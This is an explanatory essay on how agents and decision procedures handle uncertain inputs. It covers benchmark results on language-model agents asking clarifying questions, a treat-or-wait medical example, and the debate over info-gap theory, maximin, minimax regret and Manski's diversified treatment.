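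A fact can change the outcome without changing the plan. In a task about blending sweets, the best profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its recorded price, but the best blend would be the same, so the syrup price has a label of 0. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its label is 0.093.

The label also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's deadline has a label of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. The label for a 25-minute limit on each ride instead rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent that considered one fact at a time would see no reason to ask about the limit. The researchers therefore count a fact as relevant if either label is above zero.

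Unlike the value of information, the label does not depend on how likely the fact is to be true or how much time or effort it takes to ask. So a fact with a high label may not be worth asking about if it is almost certainly false.

### How well the agents asked

Four models attempted each task once. The table shows what each model learned before making its first plan, and the average loss of that plan when the model had to ask for facts and when it had them all from the start.

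| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Infeasible first plans | Loss when asking | Loss with all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the agents had all the facts, only 5 to 28 percent of their first plans were infeasible, so most failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three learned 39 to 52 percent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 percent of the twins, a small difference for agents that should be able to tell which facts matter.

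On the 17 largest tasks for which the software could prove which plan was best, even that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and learned 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the twins.

Asking about a twin can still be reasonable. The agent doesn't know that vehicle 2's deadline is 10:40 until it asks, and a deadline of 9:00 might have changed the plan. A question's value depends on all the answers the agent might get, but the label reflects only the importance of the actual fact, so even an ideal agent would ask about some twins. The infeasible plans are stronger evidence that the models asked badly, because they show that the missing facts mattered.

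Agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which reduced the average loss to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it asked almost no questions, because an agent can tell from a rejection that something is wrong. Scoring only the final plan would hide much of the difference in how well the models ask questions.

### How people answer

Tang, Fan and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They used the sessions to build a simulated operator that answers more like a person. This simulated operator produced the results in the previous table, and the next table compares it with people and with a language model that had only basic instructions.

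| | People | Basic simulator | Calibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Optimal final plans | 82% | 83% | 77% |

People gave shorter replies and often said a plan was wrong without saying why. They also disclosed slightly more facts per reply than the basic simulator, which may be why fewer first plans were infeasible with people (32.9 percent) than with the simulator (48.5 percent). The choice of simulator did not change the main finding. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to ask, its first plan was infeasible on 14 of 24 tasks with the basic simulator and 16 with the calibrated one.

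Other comparisons also find that simulated users are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

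### Noticing a gap and valuing an answer

To ask a useful question, an agent has to notice that something is missing and then judge whether the answer would matter. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested the first skill on 300 coding and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, and the agent had to resolve all of them to succeed. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for the missing information, it solved 39 percent and found 61 percent of the gaps. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17 percent and found only 23 percent of the gaps. Rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for finding gaps with well-aimed questions improved both its questions and its success rate.

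Chu and Huang (2026) tested the second skill in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* by asking seven models to decide when to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. The prompts gave all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97 percent of 324 scenarios, so at least one model can do this well when it has a complete description of the problem.

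Most of the others bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios no test was worth its price, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought in total, 61 would have been useless even if free. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

Claude Sonnet 5 also missed useful information when the step that would reveal it wasn't described as a test. In 15 scenarios, the best first step was to divide the work in a way that cost slightly more but showed how well a partner performed. Sonnet 5 chose this step only once. Seven of the scenarios had a matching version that offered an explicit audit instead, and Sonnet 5 bought the audit every time.

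An agent can also avoid some questions by looking up the answer. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) distinguishes missing facts that the agent should find for itself, such as an order number, from preferences that only the user can give, such as a colour.

### Errors in beliefs and simulated answers

An agent that calculates the value of its own questions relies on a language model to predict what the user wants, how the user will answer and what the model's estimates will be after the answer. An error in any of these predictions can make a useless question look valuable.

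If the predictions are right, free information can't make the expected result worse, because the agent can ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that this requires the updated probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, to equal the current probability. The question about relatives meets this condition. A yes has a probability of 0.366 and raises p to 0.361, while a no has a probability of 0.634 and lowers p to 0.139. The weighted average is 0.22, which is the current value of p.

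Dong and colleagues' algorithm prompts the model for a new estimate after each imagined answer, so nothing guarantees that the average of these estimates will be right. Suppose a question is irrelevant to the illness, but the model reports p = 0.17 after either answer. The program then calculates an expected loss of 0.68 instead of 0.78 and assigns the useless question a value of 0.10.

Random errors also inflate a question's estimated value, even if they average zero. If each imagined answer gives 0.22 plus a random error of about 0.10, as in the language models' repeated estimates, a useless question appears to be worth 0.15 on average. A program that picks the best of five such questions will tend to pick one whose value it has greatly overestimated.

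Calculating the new probabilities with Bayes' rule would make them average to the original probability, but the predicted answers could still be wrong. Suppose the model predicts that 60 percent of sick patients and 50 percent of healthy ones will say yes, when half of each group would. The question then appears to reduce the expected loss by 0.04, but following the answers would actually increase it by 0.05.

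A developer can check for some of these errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model does worse on average after receiving information, it must be miscalibrated or combining the evidence badly. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will move, which should not happen if only new evidence changes the belief.

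The calculation also assumes that the agent will act on its reported probabilities. If a model's actions reflect information missing from those reports, as Yamin and colleagues found, the program may ask for information the model already has. The model may also use a different threshold than the calculation does. For example, if it treats only when p is above 0.40, it will wait after either answer to the question about relatives, so asking gains nothing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that the wording of the prompt shifted the thresholds of weaker models but had little effect on those of the strongest models.

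Simulated users can distort an agent's choice between asking and acting. People left the correcting fact out of 43 percent of their replies to wrong plans, so an agent that expects a full explanation after each mistake will be too willing to act first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR still worked well with a simulated user who paid little attention, but they have not tested it with real people.

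Finally, the program can assign value only to questions about possibilities that the model has generated. REVOIR, for instance, used five possible meanings of each ambiguous question. If an agent planning rides does not include a possible limit on their length, it will assign no value to asking about one.

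## Should a procedure choose the option that tolerates the largest error?

Sometimes there is nobody to ask, or asking is not worthwhile. The physician then has to treat or wait based on an estimate that may be wrong. One proposal is to choose the action that stays acceptable under the largest error in the estimate, instead of the action with the lowest expected loss.

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, built *info-gap theory* around this idea. An info-gap is the difference between what a decision-maker knows and what they would need to know to decide reliably. He intended the theory for problems in which nobody has trustworthy probabilities for the errors. Researchers have applied it to designing trusses, protecting rare species and setting interest rates.

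### How much error an action can stand

Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, starts from an estimate, here a reported probability of illness of 0.18. The analyst places nested ranges around it, where the range of size *h* contains every probability within *h* of the estimate. The analyst doesn't have to say how large the error really is, but does need a formula for the loss at any probability in the range and a requirement, which is the highest expected loss *L* that the decision-maker would accept.

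The *robustness* of an action is the largest *h* at which the action still meets the requirement everywhere in the range. Treating does worst at the low end of the range, where its expected loss is 1 − (0.18 − h) = 0.82 + h. Waiting does worst at the high end, where its expected loss is 4(0.18 + h) = 0.72 + 4h. Setting each equal to L gives

robustness of treating = L − 0.82

robustness of waiting = (L − 0.72)/4

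with zero in place of any negative result.

| Highest acceptable loss L | Robustness of treating | Robustness of waiting | More robust action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.020 | wait |
| 0.84 | 0.020 | 0.030 | wait |
| 0.853 | 0.033 | 0.033 | either |
| 0.87 | 0.050 | 0.038 | treat |
| 0.90 | 0.080 | 0.045 | treat |
| 1.00 | any error | 0.070 | treat |

At L = 0.90, for example, treating remains acceptable down to a true probability of 0.10, which is 0.08 below the estimate. Waiting remains acceptable only up to 0.225, which is 0.045 above it. So the rule selects treating, although waiting has the lower estimated loss (0.72 against 0.82).

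A stricter requirement never increases robustness. Robustness is zero when the decision-maker requires a loss no greater than the estimate, because even the smallest error in the wrong direction breaks that requirement. Ben-Haim concludes that a decision-maker who insists on the best predicted result has no protection against error in the prediction.

The theory's counterpart for good surprises is *opportuneness*, the smallest error that would make some unexpectedly good result possible. If that result is an expected loss of 0.60, the estimate must be only 0.03 too high for waiting to achieve it, but 0.22 too low for treating to achieve it.

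The same definition works with several uncertain inputs, provided that the analyst decides how fast each range should grow. Suppose *h* counts typical errors, with a typical error of 0.05 in p and of 1 in the loss from a missed illness. At L = 0.84, with the loss from a missed illness fixed at 4, treating tolerates 0.40 typical errors and waiting tolerates 0.60. If that loss is uncertain too, treating still tolerates 0.40 but waiting tolerates only 0.30, so treating becomes the more robust action.

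### Why the robustness curves cross

If an action's robustness is plotted against L, each action in the example gives a straight line. The line starts at the action's estimated loss and climbs more slowly the more sensitive that loss is to error. In general, for losses that change linearly,

robustness = (L − estimated loss) / sensitivity.

Ben-Haim proves that two such lines cross above zero exactly when the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. In that case, the more sensitive option tolerates more error when the requirement is strict, and the less sensitive option tolerates more once the requirement is loose enough. If one option has both the better estimate and the lower sensitivity, its line starts first and climbs faster, so it stays above the other.

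At an estimate of 0.18, waiting has the lower estimated loss, but its sensitivity is 4, compared with 1 for treating, so the lines cross. At 0.22, treating has the lower estimated loss and is also less sensitive, so it is more robust under every requirement that either action can meet.

Ben-Haim illustrates this more broadly with a choice between a familiar technology and a promising new one. The new one is predicted to perform better, but people know less about how it could go wrong. Someone should probably keep the familiar technology if it is good enough for them and switch if they badly need an improvement.

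A steadier option is not always the more robust one in Ben-Haim's sense. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) treats robustness as a combination of two properties, a loss that changes slowly with the unknown factor and one that stays below a ceiling. For errors of up to five points around 0.18, treating does better on both, because its loss changes a quarter as fast and peaks at 0.87 instead of 0.92. But a physician who requires a loss of at most 0.84 would still choose waiting under info-gap theory, because waiting meets that requirement for errors of up to three points, and treating only for errors of up to two.

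### The requirement becomes the fragile input

The recommendation is to wait if the requirement is 0.84 and to treat if it is 0.87, a change of less than 4 percent in a number that most physicians have never had to state. They could say roughly how much worse a missed illness is than an unnecessary treatment, but they would find it stranger to be asked for the highest expected loss they would accept for a patient. Their answers would probably vary at least as much as the health values in the retest studies.

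The recommendation still has a switch point. For a requirement L between 0.80 and 1, treating is the more robust action when the estimate is above 0.5 − 0.375L. At L = 0.84 the recommendation switches at an estimate of 0.185, so a physician who says 0.18 one week and 0.22 the next still gets opposite advice. At L = 0.90 it switches at 0.1625, so both of those reports lead to treatment, but reports of 0.15 and 0.17 lead to opposite advice. An estimate of 0.18 is then 0.0175 from the switch point, slightly closer than the 0.02 under the ordinary rule.

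When L = 0.80, the expected loss of both actions at the ordinary switch point, the rule gives exactly the same recommendations as minimising expected loss. The robustness of the recommended action is then its reversal distance in p, which is 0.02 both for waiting at p = 0.18 and for treating at p = 0.22. Reversal distance measures how far an action is from no longer being best, and info-gap robustness generalises this to how far the action is from becoming unacceptable.

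Some decisions come with a requirement that someone can defend. Ben-Haim's examples include a regulator's limit on a machine's failure rate, an animal that starves if it loses too much energy before its next meal, and a stockbroker who only has to beat the other brokers. A health service with a fixed budget may be in a similar position. For one physician treating one patient, it is hard to see where such a requirement would come from.

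### Sniedovich's case against the theory

At the end of 2006, Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, began a public campaign against info-gap theory, which he calls "voodoo decision theory". In December 2021, after several quiet years, he announced on his website, *Info-Gap Decision Theory Campaign*, that he was resuming the campaign because of new journal articles. His tone is very harsh, but most of his argument rests on short proofs that anyone can check.

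Sniedovich's main objection is that Ben-Haim offers the theory for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a wild guess, yet the theory measures robustness outward from that estimate. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), Sniedovich proves that the result does not depend on the size of the whole region of possible values, as long as the region extends a little past the point where the best option fails. He later named the rest of the region, which cannot affect the result, "No Man's Land".

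The treat-or-wait example shows what he means. At L = 0.84, treating meets the requirement for every probability from 0.16 to 1, and waiting only for probabilities from 0 to 0.21, so the range over which treating is acceptable is four times as wide. Info-gap theory still ranks waiting higher, because treating first fails two percentage points from the estimate of 0.18 and waiting first fails three points from it. That is sensible if 0.18 is a good estimate, but if it is a guess, there seems to be no reason for a one-point difference near it to outweigh the much wider range over which treating is acceptable.

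Sniedovich gives the example of an investor who divides a fixed sum between two assets and needs a return of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60 percent into the first asset and tolerates a combined error of about 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust plan is an even split, which tolerates 14.1. With estimates of 10 and 20, the plan puts everything into the second asset, and with 20 and 10, everything into the first. An investor who admits to guessing has no grounds for preferring any of these estimates, and so no grounds for choosing the resulting plan. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Sniedovich summarises the objection as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a calculation based on a rumour cannot be relied on to produce a robust decision.

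His other two objections dispute the theory's novelty. Ben-Haim had presented it as radically different from all existing theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich replies that it is a special case of *maximin*, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s. Maximin picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

The proof treats robustness as a game. The decision-maker chooses an action and a size *h*, and an opponent picks the worst probability within *h* of the estimate. The decision-maker scores *h* if the action still meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. At L = 0.90, choosing to treat with h = 0.08 guarantees a score of 0.08. Choosing h = 0.09 scores 0, because the opponent picks a probability of 0.09, where treating has an expected loss of 0.91, which exceeds L. An action's info-gap robustness is the highest score it can guarantee.

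The remaining objection is that the measure already existed under another name. Since about 1960, engineers and mathematicians have used the *radius of stability*, the radius of the largest ball around a nominal value in which a system stays stable. Sniedovich shows in *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory* that the two definitions are identical if "stable" means "meets the requirement". Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, combines the three objections: the model is a case of maximin, it is equivalent to the radius of stability, and its local orientation makes it unfit for the severe uncertainty it is supposed to handle.

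In 2013, Keith Hayes and three colleagues reviewed the theory's use in ecology and listed four concerns. Two were Sniedovich's, the dependence on the initial estimate and the local analysis. The others were arbitrary choices about how the ranges grow, and appeals to plausibility that the theory's own assumptions rule out. Sprenger (2011), in a passage that Sniedovich reproduces in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, also points out that the measure of distance is likely to affect the result.

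In the example, which option tolerates the larger error depends on the scale used to measure it. At L = 0.85, treating fails if the probability is below 0.15, and waiting fails if it is above 0.2125. The estimate of 0.18 is 3 percentage points from the first threshold and 3.25 from the second, so waiting tolerates the larger error. Measured in log odds, the distances are 0.22 and 0.21, so treating does.

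### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim (2010) denies that the analysis is local. The ranges usually expand without limit, so an analyst who uses them has not assumed that the truth lies near the estimate. He accepts that a different best guess will usually lead to a different decision, but says that the purpose is to find out how wrong the guess can be before the decision fails. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he adds that the analyst should have confidence in an action only near the estimate if it tolerates only a small error, but much further from the estimate if it tolerates a very large one.

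This answers part of the objection. A large robustness is informative no matter how poor the estimate is, because it covers most of the values the truth could take. At L = 1.00, treating tolerates any error, so the physician can ignore the estimate. But Ben-Haim also uses robustness to *rank* actions, even when every action has a small robustness. Under severe uncertainty, a robustness of three points rather than two is no basis for choosing an action, and Ben-Haim's remark about local confidence seems to concede this.

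Ben-Haim agrees that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice, by assuming that the decision-maker had a suitable range of errors in mind, but he denies that the two methods give the same advice. Someone applying maximin in the usual way has to specify how large the error could be, while someone applying info-gap theory has to specify what result would be acceptable. Even people who agree about the size of the error can therefore reach different decisions.

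Suppose the physician is sure that 0.18 is right to within five points. The worst expected loss is 0.87 for treating and 0.92 for waiting, so maximin recommends treating. If the physician requires an expected loss of at most 0.84, info-gap theory recommends waiting, because waiting meets that requirement under larger errors in the estimate than treating does, though neither action meets it over the whole range.

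Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right, but about different claims. Sniedovich's theorem is correct, and it shows that the theory is not radically new. Ben-Haim's practical point still holds, because the game in the proof has an unusual score and a player who can choose the size of the error, so it differs from minimising the worst loss over a known range. For a program that must decide whether to treat a patient, what matters is whether its user can more easily defend a largest error or a highest acceptable loss, not the history of the formula. With elicited probabilities, I expect the error to be easier to defend, because somebody can measure it by asking again.

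### Does a more robust action succeed more often?

Ben-Haim's strongest argument is a set of *proxy theorems*. They give conditions under which the more robust action is also more likely to meet the requirement. When these conditions hold, a decision-maker can maximise the chance of success without knowing any probabilities.

The simplest version, in *Info-Gap Economics*, has one unknown number and options whose losses all rise with it. Suppose the unknown number is p, the probability of illness, and that waiting is acceptable up to p = 0.225 and a second option up to p = 0.25. The second option is then acceptable at every value of p where waiting is. It is more robust, and it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the distribution of errors.

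Treating and waiting don't fit this version, because treating fails when p is too low and waiting fails when it is too high. Another of the 2008 theorems covers losses that change linearly. It requires that the error in each option's loss, divided by that option's sensitivity, has the same distribution for every option. In the example this holds if errors in p are symmetric, so that reports are too high by a given amount as often as they are too low by it. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the more robust action is indeed the better bet:

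| Highest acceptable loss | Chance that treating meets it | Chance that waiting meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 66% | 73% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 82% |

The result can fail when errors are lopsided. Suppose a report of 0.18 is within two points of the true figure nine times in ten, but one time in ten the true figure is 0.05. At L = 0.90, treating tolerates the larger error but meets the requirement only 90 percent of the time, while waiting always meets it.

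Ben-Haim gives a more general theorem in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011), a version of which appeared in a journal as *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (2014). He proves that, when the loss is monotonic in a single unknown, ranking options by robustness gives the same order as ranking them by probability of success if and only if the ranges and the true distribution are "coherent". He acknowledges that the two rankings can disagree without such conditions.

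Coherence is a demanding condition, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. When the loss rises with the unknown, half of the definition requires the option to have the higher probability of success, and the other half requires it to tolerate more error. The theorem is correct but of little use to someone who can't check the first half. Ben-Haim answers that animals and firms whose ranges happen to be coherent will survive more often, so competition may select for them. A physician with one patient gets no such feedback. Software that has made thousands of estimates could check whether its errors are symmetric, but by then their distribution would be known fairly well, and the software could calculate the chance of success directly.

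A requirement may also have limits on both sides, as when a central bank wants to keep output from going too far above or below its target. Ben-Haim shows that robustness is generally not a proxy for success in this case, because a policy that moves output away from one limit moves it towards the other.

### Which criticisms hold when the errors are small?

Sniedovich's main objection depends on the estimate being poor. He considers the radius of stability a proper tool for small changes around a nominal value. He also accepts that good data or long experience can sometimes justify an estimate, but argues that such cases are not severe uncertainty. If reports of p are typically off by 0.02, a robustness of 0.08 covers nearly every likely error, and it does not matter what would happen if p were 0.70.

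So the objection about locality mostly doesn't apply to elicited inputs with small, known errors. The objection about the scale of measurement and the sensitivity to L remain. The points about maximin and the radius of stability are also true, but they are no reason to avoid the method.

The theory is also much less necessary when errors are small. Ben-Haim says that people who understand a problem well can use probability theory instead. According to Sniedovich, some users have moved in that direction. Hall and Harvey (2009) added assumptions that in effect make some errors more likely than others, and Rout and colleagues (2009) said that the estimate has to be reasonable. These changes make the method easier to defend, but they also reduce what it offers beyond an ordinary analysis of errors.

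Elicited inputs can also have large errors. Yamin and colleagues found that merely mentioning costs could move a small language model's stated probability by 0.16 or more. An error of that size in either direction can make whichever action the physician chooses at L = 0.90 the wrong one. The comparison between 0.08 and 0.045 then means very little, and Sniedovich's objection applies almost as he wrote it.

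Some recent methods consider more than the smallest error that makes an option fail. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) defines an index as the smallest rate *k* such that the violation of a requirement never exceeds *k* times the size of the deviation, so a lower index is better. In the treat-or-wait example at L = 0.84, with deviations measured in p, the index is 0.89 for treating and 3.85 for waiting, because waiting misses the requirement by so much if the patient is almost certainly ill. The index therefore favours treating, whereas info-gap theory favours waiting. The index also has a switch point, at L = 0.82, below which treating misses the requirement even if the estimate is exactly right. An analyst who can specify the largest plausible deviation can instead fix the radius in advance and consider every distribution inside it, as *Decision Making Needs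 Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes.

Ben-Haim has continued to apply the theory to severe uncertainty. *Asymmetric uncertainty and strategic interaction* (Ben-Haim, 2026) considers two adversaries, one of whom knows much less than the other. *Dilemmas of robustness, opportuneness and informativeness* (Ben-Haim, 2026) examines how intelligence analysts trade off how informative an assertion is against how reliable it is, using a hypothetical analysis of whether and when China will invade Taiwan. Nobody can estimate the typical error in such a judgment by asking a few hundred similar questions, so the objection to starting from a single estimate is much stronger there than in a clinic.

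Suppose 10,000 of the clinic's patients share one estimated probability of 0.18, with a normally distributed error (standard deviation 0.05) that affects them all, and the health service wants to keep the expected total loss below 9,000. Compared with waiting, the more robust option of treating everyone lowers the chance of exceeding that limit from 18 to 5 percent but raises the average total loss from 7,200 to 8,200. Treating everyone is worthwhile only if exceeding the limit does additional harm equivalent to about 7,700 units, which is more than the average total loss from waiting. A hospital that would have to close its wards might judge the harm to be that large. If exceeding the limit does no additional harm, the physician should wait.

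## How should a procedure choose when a range of inputs is plausible?

An info-gap analysis measures error outward from a single estimate. If the evidence doesn't favour any one estimate, the physician can instead give a range, such as "between 0.17 and 0.27", without saying which values inside it are more likely. Decision theorists call this a *set of probabilities*, and it contains every probability that the evidence leaves open.

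Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against using sets of probabilities but gives a good example of why people want them. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be hard to defend 54 percent, or any other exact figure, as the chance that the next object will be toothpaste.

The physician's range could mean two things. She may believe that a careful assessor would arrive at one correct figure, and that hers could be off by five points. Or she may believe that the evidence doesn't support any exact figure, however carefully anyone studies it. The same rules for choosing an action apply either way, but some objections to them depend on which she means.

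### Which actions remain open

As p rises from 0.17 to 0.27, the expected loss of treating falls from 0.83 to 0.73 and that of waiting rises from 0.68 to 1.08, so neither action is better throughout the range.

The philosopher Isaac Levi called an action *E-admissible* if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the set. The statistician Peter Walley used a looser test, *maximality*, which an action passes unless some other action has a lower expected loss under every probability in the set. Treating is best above 0.20 and waiting is best below it, so both actions pass both tests.

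The tests can disagree when there are three or more actions. Suppose the physician could also admit the patient to hospital, with a loss of 0.81 whether or not the patient is ill.

| p | Treat | Wait | Admit to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.81 |

Admission is never the best action, so it is not E-admissible. But it is better than treating when the input is 0.17 and better than waiting when the input is 0.27. It is therefore maximal, because no single alternative is better across the whole range.

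*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) objects that both tests give individual probabilities too much power. An action can pass because one probability in the set favours it, even if all the others count heavily against it. The opposite extreme is to permit an action only if it is best under every probability, but in the treat-or-wait example that permits nothing. Levi's full theory adds conditions, which depend on the decision-maker's values, for choosing among the E-admissible actions. Software that has to act will also need a way to choose among them.

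### Worst cases and regrets

*Maximin expected utility* selects the action whose worst expected utility across the set is highest. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret at a given p is its expected loss minus that of the best action at that p.

| | p = 0.17 | p = 0.27 | Worst case |
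|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of treating | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Expected loss of waiting | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Regret of treating | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Regret of waiting | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both rules select treatment. If hospital admission were also available, both would select it instead, with a worst loss of 0.81 and a largest regret of 0.13, even though no probability in the range makes it the best action. Someone who follows Levi would call choosing admission a mistake, but someone who wants protection against error might call it a sensible compromise.

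Maximin's recommendation can depend on where the analyst puts the zero in each state, whereas the recommendations from expected loss and minimax regret do not. Suppose a health service measures every result as a change from waiting. Waiting then scores 0 at every p, while treating ranges from 0.15 worse to 0.35 better. Treating has the worse worst case, so maximin now recommends waiting, although nothing about the patient has changed. Minimax regret still recommends treating because it uses the difference between the actions at each value of p.

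*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves the stronger result that, in a class of problems where data can narrow a treatment's effect only to a range, maximin rules keep the current treatment whatever the data show. Eliminating inferior rules does not narrow the choice, because no rule for these problems is at least as good as another in every case and better in some.

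### Splitting the patients

A clinic with many patients can treat some and not others. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, compares this to holding both stocks and bonds. Putting all the money into stocks rules out one kind of mistake but risks a very large one of the other kind.

Manski illustrates the idea with an invented disease, x-pox, which infects everyone and kills anyone who is not treated effectively. Researchers know that one of two treatments works but not which one, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population saves exactly half. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either policy.

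Minimax regret gives a definite answer in the treat-or-wait example. If the clinic treats a fraction *f* of its patients, its average regret per patient is 0.15f when p is 0.17 and 0.35(1 − f) when p is 0.27. Raising *f* increases one of these and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

0.15f = 0.35(1 − f), so f = 0.70.

The largest regret is then 0.105, compared with 0.15 for treating everyone.

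| Share treated | Loss at p = 0.17 | Loss at p = 0.27 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.680 | 1.080 | 0.350 |
| 70% | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.105 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.120 |
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.730 | 0.150 |

Maximin also favours splitting, but at 80 percent, where the average loss is 0.80 whatever p turns out to be.

Manski's general formula covers a choice between a familiar treatment with known welfare W and a new one whose welfare lies between L and U. The share of people who should receive the new treatment is (U − W)/(U − L). If the welfare of waiting is set to 0, treating is worth between −0.15 and 0.35, so the share is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 again.

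Splitting limits the loss if p is misjudged, but it can raise the average loss. If p is 0.22, treating everyone has an average loss of 0.78 and treating 70 percent has an average loss of 0.81, a difference of 300 units for 10,000 patients. The protection matters only if all the patients share the same unknown p, because physician errors that differ independently from patient to patient already offset one another.

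*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) gives another reason to split, which applies when the planner's concern isn't proportional to regret. For example, a planner might minimise average *squared* regret because one large mistake seems worse than several small ones. If p is equally likely to be 0.17 or 0.27, this planner treats 84 percent of patients, whereas one who minimises expected loss treats everyone.

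The case for splitting is stronger when patients arrive over several years, because results from the early ones show how well the treatment works. In one of Manski's examples, pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the usual curriculum, and a new summer programme might produce an average of anything from 0 to 4 years. The formula assigns (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5 percent of the first group to the programme. After a year, 90 percent of those assigned to it have passed their first grade, so the programme's average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9 years, and the share assigned to it rises to 40 percent. As later results arrive, the share rises to 50, 70 and finally 100 percent. At each stage, the school applies minimax regret to what it knows at the time and does not make one group of pupils worse off to learn more for the next.

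### When splitting is impossible or unfair

A single patient either gets the drug or does not. The physician could draw lots with a 70 percent chance of treatment, but after the draw the regret could still be as high as 0.15 or 0.35, depending on the result.

Splitting also fails when everyone shares the consequences, as in Manski's example of climate policy. A government could tax firms' emissions at different rates, but all the emissions enter one atmosphere, so nobody can confine the results of a bad policy to the firms that followed it.

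Splitting may be unfair even where it is possible. If the clinic chooses by lot, all patients start with the same chance of getting the drug, but some get it and others with identical charts do not. Manski points out that democracies usually want people in the same position to end up with the same treatment, as with income tax, but accept lotteries for jury service, tax audits and military drafts. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski 2025) returns to the possibility that a society might prefer equal treatment on principle. Such a society could count the unfairness as a loss or rule out splitting.

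### Reliable probabilities and the status quo

Probabilities at the edges of a range often have less evidence behind them than those in the middle. In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, Gärdenfors and Sahlin give each probability distribution a degree of reliability. The decision-maker discards the distributions that are not reliable enough and applies maximin to the rest.

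Suppose a physician has good evidence for values of p from 0.16 to 0.19 and weak evidence for values from 0.12 to 0.25. If she keeps only the well-supported values, the worst expected loss is 0.84 for treating and 0.76 for waiting, so she waits. If she also keeps the weakly supported values, the worst expected losses are 0.88 and 1.00, so she treats. Excluding unreliable values stops a far-fetched probability from controlling the decision, but it makes the recommendation depend on where she sets the cutoff for reliability.

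The economist Truman Bewley proposed instead that a person keep doing what they are doing unless a change is better under every probability in the range. A range from 0.17 to 0.27 supports both waiting and treating, so under this rule a physician who has not started treatment continues to wait, and one whose patient already takes the drug continues it.

This rule is good at preventing pointless reversals. If the physician reports 0.22 one week and 0.18 the next, each with an error of up to five points, the ranges are 0.17 to 0.27 and 0.13 to 0.23. Both include the switch point, so the physician makes no change in either week.

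But two patients with the same chart can receive opposite care indefinitely because their earlier care happened to differ. The rule also ignores how much better or worse one option could be than the other. If p lies between 0.19 and 0.60, treating could be worse than waiting by at most 0.05 and better by as much as 2.00, yet a physician who has been waiting must keep waiting.

### The ends of the range create new switch points

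Replacing an estimate with a range moves the switch points to the numbers that define the range, which are usually elicited inputs too.

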